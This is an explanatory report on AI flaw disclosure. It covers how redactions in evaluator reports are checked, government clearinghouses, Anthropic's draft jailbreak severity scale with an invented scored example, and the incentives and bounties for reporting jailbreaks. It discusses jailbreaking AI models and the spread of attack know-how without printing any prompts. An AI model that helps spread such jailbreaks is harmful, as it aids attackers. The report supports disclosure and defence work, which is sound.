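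The footnote is credible because it hurts METR's reputation for independence. It doesn't include what the researchers would have written otherwise, and the difference may have been small. Their worry wasn't purely selfish, since a harsher report could have left the public knowing less about the next incident. But even a company with no redaction rights can influence a report this way if it can refuse the next request for access.

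### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law does little to remove that freedom. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

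Under the code, companies publish summaries of their safety reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, but the EU's AI Office gets the unredacted versions. When a company gives outside evaluators free access to study a model after its release, it can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them. It can delay longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This rule is close to coordinated disclosure, and it separates danger to the public from the company's other reasons for delay better than a general confidentiality clause does.

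California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

The California law allows a developer to redact its documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could then check whether the stated reason was true. Because these rules apply only to the developer's own documents, they give an evaluator no right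 to publish, and a contract can still forbid publication.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final version closely follows California's law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Fortune (2026) discussed in August, would go further by having outside experts evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, though President Trump has called it "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord in late September. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the document doesn't specify how to carry out the reviews. OpenAI cites its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. Since the accord sets no rules for publication, a company could presumably also satisfy it with an evaluator who needs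 permission to publish anything.

### Could an independent body check redactions?

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without standards, companies can use their control over access as leverage over what evaluators report. One remedy would be to let a small, separate body settle disputes about redactions. It could read the full report, compare it with the public version and ask why each passage is missing. It would keep redactions that protect the public in place until the danger has passed, allow those that protect real trade secrets if the conclusion can stand without the missing material, and order the company to restore the rest.

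Suppose a company removes 20 passages from a report. The checkers find that 12 would help attackers, seven are trade secrets and one is neither. If the checkers published only those three numbers, readers would still learn much more than they could from 20 identical gaps. The company would also know in advance that someone would count what it removed.

METR (2026) has already done a similar check for Anthropic, reading the unredacted version of the company's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and judging the redactions by four criteria, including their scope. In an earlier edition of the review, METR (2026) put the number of withheld passages at five. Anthropic wrote the report and METR checked it, so the author and the checker were separate. When METR writes the report, someone else would have to check it, preferably someone who doesn't need the developer's goodwill.

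A company can get around such a check by leaving information out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a part of Anthropic's February risk report that had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But that part relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A checker would also need the right to ask for that evidence, or companies would summarise evidence instead of redacting it.

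Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Unlike a company that invites an evaluator, a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away, so they have less reason to fear that a harsh report will end their access. But US bank examiners' reports are generally confidential, so inspectors of that kind could solve the problem in METR's footnote without telling the public anything.

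Each checker is another person who could leak a finding. If five checkers each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a dangerous passage, they would add about half a percentage point to the risk. That seems acceptable for most findings, but perhaps not for a pathogen design, where the body could send a single biosecurity specialist to read the passage on the company's premises. A more ordinary danger is that a company could hold up a report for months by disputing each redaction, which would make the body another way to block publication. The body would therefore need a deadline, perhaps ten business days, after which any passage that nobody had shown to be dangerous or secret would be restored.

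A government body could have the legal power to see the full text, and CAISI and AISI already have staff who understand dangerous capabilities. But CAISI belongs to the department that suspended Claude Fable 5, and a company might tell evaluators less if it thought the checker's parent agency could act on what it read. A nonprofit would seem less threatening, but it would need funding from someone other than the developers, and a law or contract requiring developers to accept its decisions. Companies could add that requirement to their next agreements without a law. It would help most at the first of Anthropic's tiers, where evaluators can't publish without permission and so can't easily complain if it is withheld.

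## Who should be told of a dual-use finding first, and how is its severity judged?

An evaluator with the right to publish a dual-use finding still has to decide whom to tell first. Under coordinated disclosure in software, the finder tells the vendor first, customers then get the patch, and the finder publishes the details when the embargo ends. If several vendors use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact them all. O'Brien and colleagues quote a standard guide that describes the process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until there is no one left.

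A software vendor can normally end the embargo with a patch, but an AI developer often can't, because the dangerous ability is also the useful one. The ability to find holes in software, for example, isn't a defect in a model, and removing it would take it away from defenders too. An embargo on evidence of such an ability therefore has no natural end, so someone has to judge when defenders have had enough time.

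It is also harder to list all the providers who need a warning, as Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A jailbreak of one company's model may work on several others, and companies build AI models into their own products, often without the public knowing.

Some of the people who most need the warning don't work in AI. If a model can design dangerous proteins, a company that makes DNA to order can't fix the model, but it can refuse to make the DNA for those proteins. A power grid operator can fix the vulnerabilities that an attacker could use a model to find.

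A sensible rule is to first tell whoever can reduce the danger while the fewest other people know about it. This is easy when a single company can fix the problem, but harder when dozens of organisations have to act. Researchers have proposed two systems for these harder cases.

### A standard report and a centre to send it to

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Two of its authors, Longpre and Appel, say that many researchers who find a flaw never report it, and that others tell only one developer even though the flaw also affects other companies' systems.

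The process starts with a standard form on which the finder names the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. The form also records which policies the flaw violates and has tags that help the recipient set priorities. When the flaw lies in a model's answers, the finder should add how often the bad answer appears, such as for nine of 100 prompts, because a developer learns much more from this than from one screenshot.

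Under the paper's proposal, the finder sends the form to a new Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center works out who is affected and forwards the report to them. They might include the model's developer, the suppliers of its training data, the sites that host copies of it, companies that build apps on it, and government agencies. The public hears last, after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center sets the delay and helps to settle requests for more time.

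Anyone who has the instructions for reproducing a jailbreak can carry it out, and each recipient could leak them. If the Center sends them to 40 organisations and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. If it sends them only to the five companies whose models need fixing, the chance is 4.9%. The other 35 could get a description of the danger without the instructions, which would often be enough for a company that only needs to switch off a feature.

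The report could stall before the Center forwards it. According to their conference slides, Longpre and colleagues want a form that is quick to fill in but gives developers what they need to check, sort and reproduce each flaw. Those aims conflict, since a shorter form leaves more of the checking to the recipient. The report could also stall after the Center forwards it. If one app maker asks for another month, the Center has to decide whether everyone waits.

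The system also depends on developers having a way to receive reports. Longpre and Appel say that many companies offer only an email address. They want an interface that lets finders stay anonymous while tracking the fix, along with legal protection and bounties. They also want companies to accept reports about safety flaws, since existing bounties often cover only security flaws.

### A coordinator who warns defenders

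O'Brien and colleagues designed their 2024 proposal for dangerous capabilities, which may not involve a fixable flaw. Defenders have time to prepare only while attackers don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. The proposal is meant to lengthen that period by controlling who learns what, and in what order. Some of the risks in the last column of this table come from O'Brien and colleagues, and the others are inferences from the proposal's design.

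| Stage | Who learns | What they learn | How it could leak or stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The developer's staff, an invited evaluator or an independent researcher | The full evidence | A finder who has nobody to report to may publish instead |
| Coordination | A government office with about 15 staff | Which model it is, the test results and the planned protections, but not the architecture or training methods | Spies could steal the reports, or a backlog could build up |
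| Official response | A lead agency for each kind of risk, and its working group | Enough to check the result and plan a response | One message may reach many agencies, and some risks have no obvious agency |
| Outside defence | Software companies, grid operators or makers of DNA | What they need to protect | A vague warning may be useless, and a precise one may help attackers |

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model. Its developer discovers partway through training that the model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure so that they can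 be patched. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks do almost no damage.

In this scenario, everyone reports promptly and acts on what they are told. The closest real case is Project Glasswing, but Anthropic chose the first partners itself, and an organisation it overlooked had no public office it could ask for the same warning.

The proposal suits independent researchers less well than developers. O'Brien and colleagues expected independent researchers to send many less credible reports and a few important ones. The coordinator could give known experts an electronic signature so that their reports are read first. This would save time, but an unknown person with a serious finding would wait longest and might publish it after hearing nothing for a long time.

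Some finders may also be afraid to report. If a model reveals nuclear secrets, the person who prompted it could face criminal penalties for receiving them, though the law on such cases is not clearly settled. Evaluators may have signed confidentiality agreements that don't mention the government. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to legally protect people who report and to set deadlines for developers. They cited a 2022 US law that sets a 72-hour limit for reporting serious cyber incidents.

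The office would cost about $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At 1,000 reports, each of its 15 staff would handle about 67 a year, or one every four working days. That workload seems feasible for reports about capabilities, which should be fairly rare, but the office could not keep up with reports of individual software flaws, which AI models now find by the thousand.

### The US clearinghouse

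The US government has built a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with other agencies' help. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep people from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported vulnerabilities are real, and help get patches to users. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities.

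Since then, CISA and the Treasury have launched software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. A report that meets the requirements opens a case in VINCE, CISA's existing platform for coordinating disclosure. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that anyone can report a flaw through VINCE. Finders can stay anonymous or leave their contact details to join the discussion with vendors. The public can later read about the flaw and the suggested remedy there.

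Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The second omission is serious because a list of unpatched flaws in American infrastructure would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. In TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf warns that a large central database would attract such attackers.

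The other danger is the volume of reports. TechTarget reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month. If each took a person an hour to check, checking them all would take more than 60 people working full time for that month, before anyone wrote a patch. Removing duplicates will help, but volunteers who maintain open-source software could still receive more valid reports than they can handle. There are several other schemes for AI-found flaws, including work by the Linux Foundation, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Unless these schemes share information, two groups could receive reports of the same flaw and each assume that the other is dealing with it.

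Companies may also hesitate to tell the government about their own weaknesses. Project Fortress, whose services banks already use, promises to keep a firm's vulnerabilities confidential and away from regulators. A source quoted in American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* said he had seen no such promise about Gold Eagle. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned at the launch that the main legal protections for companies that share cyber information were authorised only until 30 September 2026.

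The order also requires the Treasury to consult the director of the National Security Agency, which has kept software flaws secret for its own use in the past. A finder could therefore reasonably ask for a promise that Gold Eagle will send every flaw to the vendor without delay.

There is little evidence yet of how well Gold Eagle works, because the launch announcement named no participating companies and gave no figures. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

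Even if Gold Eagle works perfectly, it will cover only part of what O'Brien and colleagues had in mind, because the order limits it to software vulnerabilities. It could pass on a browser flaw that an AI model had found, but it has no stated role for a jailbreak or for the discovery that a model can now break into networks by itself. The order creates a separate voluntary scheme for capabilities, in which developers can let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An outside researcher who discovers a new capability after a release has no clear place in either scheme and would have to approach the developer or a testing body such as CAISI directly.

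### Reports to developers, and between them

Researchers still report jailbreaks mainly to the developer. When Claude Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for many companies. Security researchers can use it to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model for Anthropic to review. The company's announcement gave no response times or results.

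This is similar to, but narrower than, what O'Brien and colleagues recommended to developers in 2024. They wanted each company to have an explicit route for reports of dangerous capabilities, staff who could judge them, and published response times. They also noted that a jailbreak and a capability can be hard to tell apart, because a finder often needs a jailbreak to reveal the capability. If a researcher used a jailbreak to show that Fable 5 can do something new and alarming, Anthropic would need to treat the report as both a jailbreak report and a capability report. Blocking the prompt would deal with the jailbreak but would not inform anyone outside the company about the capability.

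A report to one developer doesn't necessarily reach the others. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to share test results because they feared losing trade secrets and didn't know whether antitrust law allowed it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, was trying to become a place for such exchanges, and in 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Developers don't appear to publish how often they warn one another, so the agreement's effect is hard to judge from outside.

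A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models therefore can't assume that Anthropic will tell the other two. The safest course for now is to report it to each company separately on the same day, and to tell each one that the others have been told. That prevents a company from publishing its fix too early because it thinks nobody else is exposed.

### A repair to DNA screening

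A biosecurity project shows that researchers can give a private warning, help get the problem fixed and limit what they publish even when the fix must come from outside the AI industry. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, studied the software that DNA companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. They found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern in ways that the software did not reliably detect. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

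Before publishing, the researchers warned the makers of the screening software and worked with them to fix it. The updated software detected, on average, about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. *Science* then published the paper without the most sensitive data. IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, controls that data and reviews requests to see it, with stricter conditions for the more dangerous parts.

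Telling the developers of the design tools first would have achieved much less, because some of the tools were open-source and their developers couldn't have withdrawn the copies people already had. The companies that screen DNA orders could address the problem, and the few groups that make their screening software could share the details without telling hundreds of people. There may be no equivalent of the screening companies for a jailbreak, since a cyberattack can come through any piece of software.

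The arrangement for the data also provides a secure way to share the full results with the people who need them, which the H5N1 debate lacked. Because an outside body vets applicants, Wittmann and colleagues could publish their conclusion and still let other scientists check it. A determined state might get past that vetting, and the repaired software still missed about 3% of the most worrying designs. Better software also doesn't help if a DNA company doesn't screen its orders.

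### Anthropic's severity scale

Wittmann and colleagues could take months over the repair because the people involved agreed that the problem was serious. In other cases people often disagree about severity, and how they resolve this determines who hears about a finding and how fast they act. O'Brien and colleagues wanted standards for judging severity, and warned that labels alone would not be enough. One official might call a capability "high" risk if it could be expected to cause ten deaths, and another might keep the word for a thousand or more.

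After the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If "several" means three, a critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a low one, and a rating that is off by one level misstates the severity by a factor of three.

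The level depends on four scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Attackers could already do this | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
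| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known jailbreak into an attack | The user needs skill with AI models and does much of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the jailbreak | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

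Capability gain and ease of weaponisation measure different skills. A jailbreak might produce attacks that impress a professional hacker but be usable only by someone who has long practice with language models, or it might work for anyone who can paste a prompt but produce only what a beginner's guide contains.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but never lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if it becomes much worse in combination with another open finding.

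The floor rule prevents a developer under commercial pressure from adding up the four scores and then arguing the result down a level, but the same pressure can still affect the scores themselves.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model at the time and it had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreak is therefore rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

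Software companies often use CVSS, which gives a vulnerability a numerical score, but critics consider it subjective and too focused on technical severity. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended following SSVC, a system that CISA uses, because it produces a decision such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". Anthropic's scale is more like CVSS. An official who learns that a jailbreak is rated CJS-3 knows how severe someone judged it to be, but still has to decide whether to wait a week for the repair or demand one immediately.

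### Scoring one jailbreak

In the invented example below, a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes a hosted model write attacks on websites and reports it privately to the developer.

| Axis | What she found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Skilled attackers could work faster, but a third of the attacks fail and an expert has to weed them out | 2 out of 4 |
| Breadth | It works on four of the ten kinds of website flaw she tried | Middling |
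| Ease of weaponisation | Anyone who has the prompt can use it | High |
| Discoverability | She needed three months to find it and has told only the developer | 0 |

The failed attacks matter because Anthropic lowers the capability gain score when the attacker still has to supply expert judgement. If nearly every attack worked, that score might be 3. Suppose the four scores as they stand come to CJS-2, or medium.

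The developer is slow to reply, and after four months the researcher posts the prompt online. Discoverability goes from zero to the maximum, which could raise the jailbreak to CJS-3. If one of the attacks had also exposed an unknown flaw in software that millions of websites use, reviewers could have raised the level on the first day. They would also need to tell the software's maintainer, because fixing the jailbreak wouldn't fix the software.

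A year later, free tools can produce all the same attacks. The jailbreak's capability gain is now zero, so its rating falls to CJS-0, even though the prompt is still online and still works. This rating correctly reflects how much the jailbreak adds for an attacker, but it would do little to reassure someone who runs a website, because attacks that once required a jailbreak are now available to everyone.

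### Who scores it, and against what?

Anthropic reviews reports about its own model, and it has reasons to prefer low scores. A high score can lead to an expensive repair that also blocks harmless requests, or to a call from the government. Scoring stops if the capability gain is 0, so that judgement has an especially large effect on the rating. If the researcher thinks the gain is 2 and the developer thinks it is 0, the jailbreak drops from medium to informational, and nobody scores the other three axes.

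This judgement was also central to the dispute over Fable 5. Two weeks after the order, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the severity of that bypass as contested. The comparison with existing tools is reasonable, but it was Anthropic's main argument in the dispute, so the government may see the scale as Anthropic's position presented as a standard.

A jailbreak can also score zero by accident if its finder tried it only on easy targets, as Amazon's researchers may have done. The developer should have to test the jailbreak on something existing tools can't do before accepting a zero.

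The simplest protection against self-scoring is to have more people score. The finder, the developer and an outside expert could each score the finding independently. If two chose CJS-2 and one chose CJS-0, they would at least know which axis they disagreed on. The higher level could apply until they agreed, since a week of unnecessary caution usually does less harm than a week of neglect. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2024 that an invited evaluator and a company had no clear way to resolve such a disagreement.

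Judging severity against the best tools currently available can hide gradual gains, and adding more scorers doesn't fix this. The Frontier Model Forum makes the general point that a capability that seems advanced today may become commonplace. Suppose that each new model is 10% better at finding flaws than the best tool available when it comes out. No single release would look alarming compared with the one before, but after eight releases the ability would have more than doubled. Several experts similarly warned O'Brien and colleagues that a system built to notice sudden jumps would miss danger that accumulates in small steps. Scoring each jailbreak a second time against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026, would show the accumulated gain.

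A jailbreak that works on several companies' models can be rated less severe than it is. Suppose each of five developers counts the other four's jailbroken models among the tools attackers already have. Each will find that its own model adds nothing, so all five could report CJS-0 for a jailbreak that gives attackers a real advantage. To avoid this, the developers would have to leave affected models out of the baseline. They can do that only if they know the same jailbreak affects the others, which is another reason for them to share reports.

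It makes sense for a jailbreak's discoverability score to rise after publication, since more attackers then have the jailbreak. But Anthropic's draft allows a score of zero when a trusted reporter keeps a jailbreak confidential, and a full score when the jailbreak is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher found in ten minutes and told nobody else about meets both descriptions. The full score seems right, because someone else could find it just as quickly. The developer also decides whom to trust, so the same jailbreak might score zero if it came from METR and more if it came from a stranger.

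A low score for confidential findings may also weaken the incentive to repair them. If a developer fixes the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, a report that a researcher keeps private will wait behind those posted online. She could move it up the list by publishing it, which would defeat the purpose of coordinated disclosure. The developer could avoid this by scoring every private report twice, once as things stand and once as if the jailbreak were already public. It would use the first score to decide how urgently to warn others and the second to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

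## What makes researchers report privately instead of publishing or staying silent?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can publish it, report it privately to the developer, or tell nobody. Coordinated disclosure depends on private reporting being the best of these options for the researcher.

This model is the report's own, and its dollar figures are invented. A researcher who publishes gains a reputation worth V (in job offers, grants or attention) but faces an expected penalty L, such as a closed account or a lawsuit. Staying silent is worth zero. A researcher who reports privately receives a bounty B and still has a share s of V after the embargo, but spends effort c writing the report and answering the developer's questions. Reporting is therefore worth more than publishing when B is greater than (1 − s)V + c − L.

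Suppose V is 20,000, s is 0.6, c is 2,000 and nobody punishes publication. Publishing is worth 20,000. Reporting without a bounty is worth 10,000 (12,000 in delayed reputation minus 2,000 in effort), so the bounty has to exceed 10,000 for reporting to be the better choice. If the developer insists on permanent confidentiality, s drops to zero and the bounty has to exceed 22,000, which is 12,000 more per report.

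A developer that relies on threats instead of rewards can push researchers into silence, even though threats look cheaper. Suppose the developer pays no bounty, allows no credit and raises L to 25,000. Publishing is then worth −5,000 to the researcher and reporting privately is worth −2,000, so the researcher does better by staying silent.

| Penalty for publishing | Bounty | Credit | Publish | Report | Best choice |
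|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | After an embargo | 20,000 | 10,000 | Publish |
| 0 | 15,000 | After an embargo | 20,000 | 25,000 | Report |
| 0 | 15,000 | Never | 20,000 | 13,000 | Publish |
| 25,000 | 0 | Never | −5,000 | −2,000 | Stay silent |
| 25,000 | 0 | After an embargo | −5,000 | 10,000 | Report |

Penalties alone suppress private reports as well as publication, so the developer never hears about the flaw and it stays open until someone else finds it. But if researchers can publish under their own names after an embargo, the same penalties make private reporting their best choice, even without a bounty.

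In these examples, only publication carries a penalty. But if the terms of service forbid the test itself, a researcher who reports privately also admits to breaking them. Suppose the expected penalty for a private report is 15,000. A researcher who would have gained 10,000 from delayed credit now expects to lose 5,000, so she stays silent. She may also decide not to run the test at all.

Many people would report a dangerous flaw for free because they want it fixed, so the bounty needed to persuade them is smaller. The model also leaves out people who would sell a jailbreak to criminals.

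### Account bans and terms of service

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of service of companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the work that reveals jailbreaks. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal, or it could sue. Some researchers had already lost their accounts without warning.

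A ban over one project can also stop a researcher's other work on the same model, because she may need the same account for all of it. Longpre and colleagues describe several ways people respond to this risk. Some wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Others study milder problems than they otherwise would, or share a finding only with close contacts. Sharing a jailbreak this way is probably worse than staying silent, because more people then have it and the developer still can't fix it.

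These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from the protections the paper proposes. They are good evidence that the fear exists, but they don't show how many studies it has prevented. The memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) describes the situation as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws, but it isn't independent confirmation, because its authors, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, also co-wrote the paper.

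Longpre and colleagues compared the written policies of seven AI developers in March 2024. Four had a partial safe harbour and none had a complete one. A safe harbour is a promise that good-faith research won't lead to certain penalties. Three developers had a partial process for appealing against a suspension, and the other four had none.

The penalties also fall on the wrong people. A university researcher works under her own name and will need her account next year, while someone who wants to misuse the AI model can often open another account under a false name. L is therefore much larger for the person most likely to report the jailbreak than for the person most likely to use it.

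### Legal and technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want developers to protect good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure policy in two ways. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers for such work, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Researchers need both because a company that has only promised not to sue can still suspend their accounts.

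Two American laws make the legal promise important. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the first law for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop recounts. But that policy applies to prosecutors, and a company can still sue. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company sought to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking, according to a post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University.

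Researchers also petitioned for an exemption from Section 1201 for research on bias in AI models. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the US Copyright Office, which concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. An exemption would have removed one legal risk, but it would not have made companies restore accounts they had closed, so researchers still depend mainly on what each company promises.

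Those promises have mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. In 2024 OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models if researchers properly disclosed their findings, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers couldn't know whether they were protected until the company had seen their findings.

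In January 2026 the flaw-reporting platform HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and give the testers legal protection. It isn't clear which leading developers have adopted it. HackerOne's record for a vulnerability programme that Anthropic has since replaced lists the platform's general safe harbour as in force but leaves the field for the AI version blank. Anthropic may have declined the AI version, or nobody may have filled in the field, and the record doesn't show what the replacement programme offers. OpenAI's 2024 extension remains the clearest published commitment by a large developer to protect research on model safety.

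One objection to safe harbour is that it will shelter bad actors, since someone caught extracting attack code from a model could claim to have been doing research. The Knight post's response is that the protection depends on obeying the law and following strict disclosure rules, which a company or court can check afterwards. HackerOne likewise excludes bad-faith research, such as research done for extortion, from its general safe harbour.

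This is a good reply for lawsuits, which also come after the event. A criminal who uses a jailbreak to break into a hospital's network gains nothing from a promise that protects only good-faith research. The reply is weaker for account suspensions, because the developer has to decide while the person is still using the model. Suppose 1,000 accounts repeatedly attempt jailbreaks, and 50 of them belong to researchers. If claiming to be a researcher is enough to keep an account open, the other 950 users will make the same claim.

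Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. If researchers register beforehand, the developer can keep their accounts open and close the others. But registration favours people with institutional backing. A self-taught researcher would have to rely on the appeal and might spend weeks without an account, though this would still be better than having no appeal.

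Checking afterwards is also too late for a pathogen design, because the user would keep it even if the company closed the account. So a developer can reasonably limit its technical safe harbour for hazardous biology to people it has vetted. Both companies already admit only vetted people to their biological bounties.

### What the bounties pay for

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The company's first bounty for the filters that block such answers offered up to $15,000. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for universal biological jailbreaks to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme.

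| Bounty or reporting programme | Top payment | Who can take part | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Permanent unless Anthropic consents to disclosure |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants with a ChatGPT account | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | No sum announced | Security researchers | No terms announced |

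Participants in Anthropic's biological programme may say that it exists and that they take part. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed, or any details of the filters. The agreement for an earlier OpenAI round covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*.

These terms put s close to zero, so the researcher in the model would need a bounty of about 22,000. The advertised sums exceed that, but they are maximums. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale and decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough. Suppose a researcher already has a jailbreak, is deciding whether to enter it, and will receive either the full sum or nothing. She would need to be at least 63% confident of being paid by Anthropic, or 44% by OpenAI. At OpenAI's old reward of $25,000, she would have needed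 to be 88% confident. (After she has signed, publishing would also breach a contract, so a smaller bounty would keep her from doing it.)

People who start without a jailbreak are much less likely to be paid. Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work in its 2025 public test, or roughly $15 an hour, and almost all participants received nothing. In its earlier round, OpenAI reserved the full $25,000 for the first person to find a universal jailbreak. Anyone who found one later could receive only a smaller award, at the company's discretion.

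Anthropic also gives accepted participants free access to a version of its latest protected model for authorised testing. This works much like a technical safe harbour, and it may be worth as much as the uncertain prize to an academic with a small budget.

Researchers who find other kinds of flaw have less to gain. OpenAI said its public safety bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks because it handles certain kinds in private campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear, specific fix, but a researcher can't count on an exception when deciding whether to spend a month on a problem.

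### Credit and a date for publication

A developer can also make reporting more attractive by increasing s. In ordinary software security, vendors often thank the finder by name when they release a patch, and many finders publish after a fixed deadline even if the patch isn't ready. Neither Anthropic, in the rules for its biological bounty, nor OpenAI, in its July announcement, promises named credit or a publication date.

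Under the model's assumptions, each additional tenth of V that the researcher keeps lowers the minimum bounty by 2,000. If named credit raises s from 0.6 to 0.8, the bounty only has to exceed 6,000. If the researcher needs the developer's consent to publish and thinks she has an even chance of getting it, s falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the bounty has to exceed 16,000. A fixed publication date removes that uncertainty without costing the developer any money.

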